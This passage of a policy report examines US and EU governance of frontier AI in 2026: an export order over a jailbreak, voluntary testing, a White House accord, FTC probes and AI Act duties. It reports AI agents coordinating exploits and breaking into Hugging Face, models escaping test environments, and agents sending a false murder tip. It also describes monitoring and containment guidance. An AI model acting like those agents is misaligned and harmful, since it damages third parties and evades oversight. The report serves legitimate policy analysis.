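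The order went beyond those countries, covering a Canadian programmer as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible. In an analysis on Mondaq (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern, but it finds no precedent for using this power against every foreign person. Commerce could reply that a hostile service would be unlikely to sign up under its own name. The intermediary platform that sent Anthropic the chikungunya request had also got around regional restrictions, which lends this argument some support, but the same argument would justify worldwide controls on almost anything sold online.

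A more basic problem is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. When someone in Toronto asks Claude a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border. BIS had told companies in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when the letter was sent. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a "release" of it, and a deemed export requires a release.

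Supporters of the order have three main ways around this problem. One is to treat the weights themselves as the controlled technology. Rozenshtein considers this the best fit with the law, but such a control would apply only to people who handle the weights, such as Anthropic's foreign employees, and not to ordinary customers. It might also exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

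Another is to treat the model's answers as technology. If an answer contains information needed to build a controlled cyberattack tool, giving it to a foreigner could be an export. But the letter covered entire models, including their answers on harmless subjects such as cooking and tax returns. Commerce would have to show that Fable 5's filters were too unreliable to separate the two kinds of answer, and that depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

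The remaining argument is that enough access to a model could amount to a transfer of the technology, because of distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the EAR do not treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. A chatbot's answers reveal even less about the underlying system, so it is hard to see why they should count as one.

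In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The bill had still not become law in November, when BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips anyway. That rule suggests that BIS now takes a broader view of its powers, but the rule does not cover the use of AI models.

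Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible three days after the order, before its text was public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written with the text available, calls that basis "novel and uncertain". Based on the published arguments, the order against foreign customers looks vulnerable, and a narrower order covering the weights would probably have been easier to defend.

A court almost had to decide whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and asking the court to set the order aside. Legion's developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

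*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* ended without a ruling because the company voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Anthropic, which was never a party to the case, chose to negotiate over the order instead of suing. If Commerce sends another such letter, the recipient will face the same legal uncertainty and may have only hours to decide whether to comply.

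### What the order achieved and what it cost

The order led Anthropic to work with the government on a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the filter stops a request, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before.

The order probably had little effect on attackers. Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm, and anyone who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could have got it from another model. The best case for the order is that officials could not be sure of this on 12 June and preferred to stop access while they checked. That would justify a short suspension better than one of 18 days, unless the talks revealed something that neither side has disclosed.

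The government also gained influence over later releases. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. It also promised to promptly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Ten days before the licence order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that route, so developers had good reason after June to doubt that the scheme was entirely voluntary.

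The order mostly harmed people who had no part in the dispute. Anthropic said it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their work lost access overnight, and Axios reported that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Some European politicians called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

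The order also halted defensive work by partners who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software. They had to stop for two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer because Commerce's permission of 26 June covered only approved US organisations. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, quotes one critic who called the order an own goal for national defence. The disruption would have been smaller if Commerce had exempted these partners from the start.

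During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect information on users' citizenship and nationality. With this information, it could obey a future order by cutting off only foreigners. That would spare American customers, but it would also make such an order easier to impose.

Commerce's choice of target also caused suspicion. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow some military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. OpenAI received no such letter for GPT-5.5, although Anthropic says that model could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. But OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company officials were worried about. The suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss because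 Commerce never published a standard that applied to both companies.

### What a fairer procedure would have needed

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026) lists them all. The members asked what evidence supported the order, who had produced it and whether other public models had the same capability. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what it had to do to get the order lifted.

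Anthropic may have had very little time to respond. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, says the models went offline within 24 hours of the complaint. How to interpret Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to act depends partly on how long the company had to examine the evidence.

The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. His answer describes how BIS normally handles such letters, but it does not explain why a letter that also relied on the emerging-technology power could skip the process that power requires.

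Several committee members were unhappy with this way of making policy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, complained that major decisions increasingly came in private letters to single companies rather than in rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before it paid for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

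Speed is the best argument for Kessler's approach. If a jailbreak really turned a public model into a cyberweapon, a government could not spend two months collecting comments. But it could issue an emergency order that expired after a few days unless a second body confirmed it. During that time, the developer could see the evidence, under secrecy rules if necessary, and run the same tests on its competitors' models. The order could also let known defenders keep their access. Commerce could still have acted on the evening of 12 June with these safeguards in place.

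Commerce could publish its criteria for later cases. CAISI already tests frontier models, but Hoefer notes that no public standard links its findings to particular restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests in its Mondaq analysis that BIS use 0Y521, an existing temporary category on the control list, to specify which technical features concern it. Developers could then see whether their models were likely to need a licence. Anthropic wanted Congress to go further and create a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process with clear rules.

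### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and officials had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
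| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | One technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is already well known and online |

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon a jailbreak could cause harm. A technique that unlocked every kind of hacking help but took an expert a month to reproduce would score high on breadth and low on ease. A technique that anyone could copy from a web forum would score high on discoverability, even if it revealed only what is in an ordinary textbook.

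By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain and breadth. The company did not publish scores for the other two criteria, which also affect how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also announced a team to watch for reports around the clock and a programme through which outside researchers could submit suspected jailbreaks.

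Anthropic did not explain in its proposal how to combine the four scores or what score should lead a government to act. The capability criterion would also loosen over time, as Amazon's and Meta's thresholds do. A common scale needs an independent scorer, because Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about the facts that the scores would depend on.

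## The US voluntary testing framework and the White House accord

Ten days before the licence order against Anthropic, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Neither document contains a penalty for a developer that declines to take part or breaks its commitments. But the government has already forced one company to withdraw two models, and critics on both the left and the right doubt that developers are free to refuse.

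### Executive Order 14409 step by step

Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* attributes the order to models such as Claude Mythos, whose skill at exploiting software flaws changed the views of an administration that had resisted AI rules. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the government's review period is 30 days in the final text, down from 90 days in a draft that Trump abandoned in May.

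The testing scheme is in section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to build it. The NSA is an intelligence agency that also protects military networks, and CISA helps protect civilian ones.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting other security officials. The agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model scored. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the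 scheme.

The agencies also had to design a framework that developers could join. A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect trade secrets and guard against leaks. This happens before the model goes to other "trusted partners", organisations that get early access, usually to defend important systems. The order does not limit how long these partners may have the model before its public release, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

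Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. In another section of the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could help small hospitals that would otherwise wait for an open-weight equivalent. But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it is unclear who would pay for such services.

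Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute anyway, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt. The clause gives developers limited protection because it restricts only what officials can do under section 3, while section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Commerce's letter to Anthropic relied on export control law, so it did not conflict with section 3(c). Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision has no remedy under the order itself.

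A month is probably long enough to measure a model's abilities if the tests already exist (AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days), but it is far too short to repair the software that such a model can break into. The order therefore also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check newly found flaws and coordinate patches. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow. Storing sensitive details about frontier models on government systems would also give hackers a new target.

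### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The White House decided not to publish it, and it was still secret in mid-October.

Most of what is known comes from people who described the meeting to reporters. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch, and officials from several agencies then review it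 for up to 30 days. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's employees face limits on using it.

The limits on employees are unusual because most proposals for government testing have ignored how companies use unreleased models internally. But they apply only when a model is close to launch, so a company could use it on its own systems for months before the government saw it.

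Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Developers that publish their weights therefore avoid a possible month-long delay, although some fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington. Including them would probably have achieved little, since the framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that."

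The secrecy has left other basic points unclear. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks who has access to the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework does not seem to prevent all such sharing, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its launch in November.

### How the process worked for GPT-5.6

The government began influencing releases before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did so under pressure from the administration. OpenAI called this the best way to reach wider access but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

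De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the restricted stage lasted about two weeks. She found no published criteria or defined timetable for the review. By early August, roughly 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models, but nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen them. Days after Trump signed the executive order, the administration also reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

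Two weeks is a modest delay for a model with serious hacking skills, and early access may have given some defenders a head start. Outsiders can't tell how much the delay helped, because neither the government nor OpenAI has published what the review found or what changed before the wider release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence, tighter guardrails on cards* lists the company signatories as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk). Amazon and Microsoft, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

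The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December they met administration officials and agreed on the first deadlines, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and use, and keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
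| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks, so it is broader than the executive order. Unlike most company frameworks, it contains no capability threshold and no promise to withhold a model whose safeguards are not ready. The auditor checks whether a company's controls operate "as intended", so a weak control that worked as designed could pass.

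Each company also chooses its own auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord has no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, but under the December deadlines they must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. There is no date for a first audit report.

The accord may change little for Anthropic, which already commissions an outside check of its safety procedures about once a year. It could matter more for Nvidia, whose framework sets no capability thresholds. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, companies that had already hired auditors and set up board committees would have less reason to oppose the law.

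### The case for self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He has argued that new rules would hold back American technology and that prosecutors and courts can already deal with misconduct. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a senior member of the task force, said adversaries would keep advancing if the United States slowed down.

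This approach has some merit. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told WBOI that developers need room to innovate in safety as well as in capabilities. The accord also set deadlines within about four months of its signing, while a federal law could have taken years.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should trust the companies' intentions so much. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, since the American people suffer the consequences of unsafe decisions. The administration can reply that companies are already liable for harm under existing law, which is a reasonable answer for a hacked website but much less convincing for a biological attack, where the damage could exceed what a company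 could pay and a court case would come after the deaths.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The accord's promise about unintended hacking followed several incidents in which AI models attacked outside systems during tests. The most serious was the intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still ranked it as the company's worst case of unexpected model behaviour in late September.

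Two OpenAI security researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, explained at the Black Hat conference in August how it developed. In early May, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were struggling with security exercises in tests involving an unreleased model. They began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. According to Nolan's account of the talk, the notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

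The August framework would probably not have prevented this, since developers submit models for review only when the models are nearly ready to launch. The accord's first layer is more relevant because it covers training as well as deployment, but it lets each company decide how closely to watch its agents.

Other companies have reported similar incidents. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet through a configuration mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, then broke into another firm's systems and changed them. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems from a test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

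### The October guidance on incidents

On 16 October, the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten practices for handling such incidents. NIST houses the testing centre CAISI, which by then had been renamed CAISSI because Trump had ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw partly on the centre's experience of testing frontier models.

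National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance's main term, "control incident", means an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. If a criminal tricks an agent into attacking someone, the agent has followed an instruction, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. The guidance therefore deals with only part of the danger from weaponisable capabilities and does not cover, for example, a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot.

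Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. They should give each agent only the access it needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and keep the agent away from the monitors and their logs. They should also plant "canaries", hidden alarms that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. After an incident, developers should shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones, and preserve the evidence. Before restarting, they should verify that the improved controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it.

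The guidance also recommends telling everyone whose systems an agent compromised. After making any legally required reports, a developer can voluntarily send further details, including accounts of near misses, to CAISSI and the NSA.

These are sensible and fairly demanding practices, but developers do not have to follow them. The legal analysis in National Law Review nevertheless predicts that they will become a benchmark for reasonable care. If an agent damaged another company's systems, the victim could argue in court that the developer had ignored published government advice. That gives the guidance some indirect legal force, mainly where a victim can identify the developer and afford to sue.

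### The Federal Trade Commission and broken promises

The accord has no penalty clause, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to act if a signatory misleads the public about keeping it. A statement is generally deceptive in law if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the agency could use this power against companies that break their promises under the accord.

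The promise to have an external auditor by 31 December is easier to enforce than the promise of "robust" internal controls, because it can be checked, while "robust" is too vague to support much of a case. If a company told customers that it had hired an auditor when it had not, the FTC would have a simple case. The case would be much weaker if the company openly admitted missing the deadline, because missing a target is not in itself deceptive. The dates also come from a White House statement, so the FTC would probably need to show what the company itself had told the public.

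The agency can also act against "unfair" practices, even when a company has broken no promise. These are generally practices that cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. This power may fit the Hugging Face intrusion better, since the victim was not relying on OpenAI's claims about a product. OpenAI's safety framework could still matter, because investigators could compare the security OpenAI promises in it for a "High" model such as GPT-5.6 Sol with the controls the company had in place.

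On 30 September, the day after the companies signed the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes a person with knowledge of the inquiry who expected it to look at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. The same person said the agency had taken its first steps in the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

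In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The demand for marketing material is consistent with a deception inquiry, in which the agency compares a company's public claims with its conduct. The FTC has not announced that it found a violation.

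Even a successful case would be a limited safety control. The FTC normally acts after a company has made a misleading claim or caused harm. In a first deception case, it usually obtains an order to stop, and the company can be fined if it breaks that order. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson attended the White House meeting on the accord and helps lead the task force that coordinates the administration's AI policy. That role could help him notice broken promises, but it could also discourage him from pursuing companies the president has praised.

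### How voluntary is it?

Adam Conner and several other critics argue that the United States has in fact created a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June 2026 by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, similarly describes the executive order as an involuntary preapproval scheme in practice, and cites the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

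The best evidence for this view is the threat of export controls, which the head of BIS hinted at before Congress. A developer that refuses a 30-day review risks suddenly losing its foreign customers, and perhaps its American ones too. Few companies would take that risk to launch a product a month earlier. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6 also reads as if the company accepted a process it disliked.

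Officials have increasingly spoken as though cooperation were compulsory. In October, Anthropic reported that its agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website and sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created on 4 October, responded that AI companies "must" disclose incidents promptly and that it would not tolerate delays. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* notes that the task force named no penalty or means of enforcement.

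Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting and had 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around 1 February 2027. Kupor has said that officials want to verify companies' safety claims themselves. These plans suggest the administration recognises the limits of self-policing, though Trump still rejects broader regulation.

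Supporters of the framework can fairly reply that no law requires a developer to submit a model, and that a court could not punish one for declining. The government would have to rely on some other power to compel testing, and the legal basis for using export controls against a hosted model is doubtful. A large developer with good lawyers might therefore refuse and win in court. Until one tries, the framework is more accurately described as "voluntary under threat" than as "voluntary" or "licensing".

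An actual licensing system would also give developers more protection. A licence applicant can usually read the criteria, get a decision within a set time and appeal against it. Public law gives developers in the August framework none of these assurances. The public is no better protected, since a company that successfully resists pressure can release a dangerous model without breaking any rule.

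### Limiting the government's discretion

Londono welcomes the accord as a form of self-regulation but worries that it does not specify when, how or with what tools the government may intervene. He had similarly warned in June that officials could use the choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic was already in such a conflict over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

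Without published criteria, a company cannot show that officials treated it worse than a competitor with a similar model. Officials can answer that publishing the benchmark would help developers train their models to pass it and could reveal what the NSA knows about cyberattacks.

De Mooy suggests that the government could keep its AI tests secret but publish, and regularly update, the kinds of capability that lead to a review. The US has long published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that trigger export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified. She also proposes that a developer should be free to release its model when the review period expires, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. That would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it would put pressure on a small testing team to finish on time, and a dangerous model could be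 released if the team didn't.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. The NSA's director currently both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The research centres already work on AI and cybersecurity in secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, which would give a small utility a clearer basis for requesting access.

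The federation acknowledges that an extra assessor would cost time and money, but argues that existing defence contracts would keep the burden manageable. A harder problem is that the centres depend on government funding, so they would be better placed to resist pressure from a developer than to tell the NSA that it had set the threshold in the wrong place. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* would instead give the leading role to the civilian testing centre at NIST. That would separate evaluation from intelligence work, but the centre would need enough independence to publish findings that the White House disliked.

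Better assessors would make the government's decisions more reliable, and published criteria would make those decisions easier to predict. But under the executive order, even the best assessor could examine only the models that developers chose to submit and could not stop a release.

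## The EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a developer's model and can tell the developer to take it off the market. The American executive order provides neither power. The Act's duties for the most capable models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. By early December 2026, the only new power it had publicly used was the mildest, requesting information.

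### How a model comes under the rules

The Act covers "general-purpose" AI models, which can do many tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

The main test for systemic risk is the computing power used in training. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current law. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the abandoned US AI Diffusion Rule. Engineers commonly estimate that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters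 and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice is often due long before a release. A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this to the Commission.

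The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so by itself or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation is useful because better training methods keep reducing the computing power that a given capability requires. But it applies only to general-purpose models, so a small, specialised model that designs viruses from genetic data would probably fall outside these rules.

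The rules apply to any developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before offering the model. If the representative concludes that the developer is breaking its duties, the representative must resign and inform the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

The Act excuses free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they carry systemic risk. This is stricter than the August framework in the United States, which appears to exclude open models. However, the Act's duties have little effect once a model's weights are public.

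Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness, a news service on EU policy. The extension does not cover Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which both came out in 2026.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on how people use AI, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It left the four systemic-risk duties in place and on schedule.

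### The four duties

Article 55 of the Act first requires developers to evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and the developer must document the results. The Act does not name particular tests, which keeps it from going out of date. However, two developers could choose tests of very different difficulty and both claim to meet the standard.

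Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development, release or use. The Act sets no maximum level of risk, and no capability automatically bars a model from sale. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, went further than the Act in an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. OpenAI released Astra after rating it "Critical". Under Article 55, regulators would ask whether OpenAI had reduced the risk enough.

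A developer must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software company, like the one at Hugging Face, does not clearly match any of these harms. Near misses are not covered, so a company that blocked a request for help with a dangerous virus would not have to report it under this definition.

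Finally, the developer must provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty covers theft of the model's weights, but the law does not specify which kinds of attackers the protection should be able to stop.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Without further guidance, a court would find the words "adequate" and "state of the art" hard to apply. Independent experts therefore wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers the duties in Article 55.

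CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) defines the CBRN risk as a model significantly lowering the barriers for attackers, or significantly increasing the harm they can do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. It applies the same two tests to large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including those that use automated searches for software flaws. The test for increased harm covers help for skilled attackers, a group that most company frameworks neglect.

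Under the code, each developer defines its own levels of risk based on what its models can do, decides which safeguards each level requires, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic already did, but the code adds some important requirements. Signatories must cover cyberattacks, which the capability thresholds in Anthropic's own policy leave out. They must give the AI Office their framework and a report on each new model, including the evaluations and the reasons for releasing it. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

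Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outsiders not working for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer should expect given the model's capabilities. The code does not explicitly require protection against foreign intelligence services, so each developer judges for itself whether to expect them, though one with a model as valuable as Mythos 5 could hardly ignore them. The code also makes no exception for skilled insiders, whom Anthropic removed from the attackers covered by its own security standard in May 2025.

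The main measures for protecting unreleased weights are:

| Danger | Measure |
|---|---|
| Forgotten copies | Keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights |
| Copying to an outside device | Control access and raise an alert when someone tries it |
| Theft from storage or in transit | Encrypt the weights and guard the keys |
| Theft while the model is running | Decrypt only into temporary memory and use hardware that shields the data |
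| Break-ins at data centres | Admit only necessary staff and inspect the sites |
| Leaks through software | Limit which people and programs can reach the weights, and how fast data can leave |
| Insiders | Check the background of staff with access and give them a way to report concerns |
| Escape by the model itself | Run the model in a sealed environment |

A developer can replace these measures with others that achieve the same aims. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that the chapter combines cyber and physical security with protection against insiders.

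The code's security commitment does not require signatories to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exception makes some sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tasks, so the commitment might cover a leading model for less than a year.

The code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The breach category explicitly includes cyberattacks and stolen weights, so it fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than the Act's own definition does. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which gives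 little protection when a company is slow to notice, as OpenAI was when it took a week.

### What signing changes

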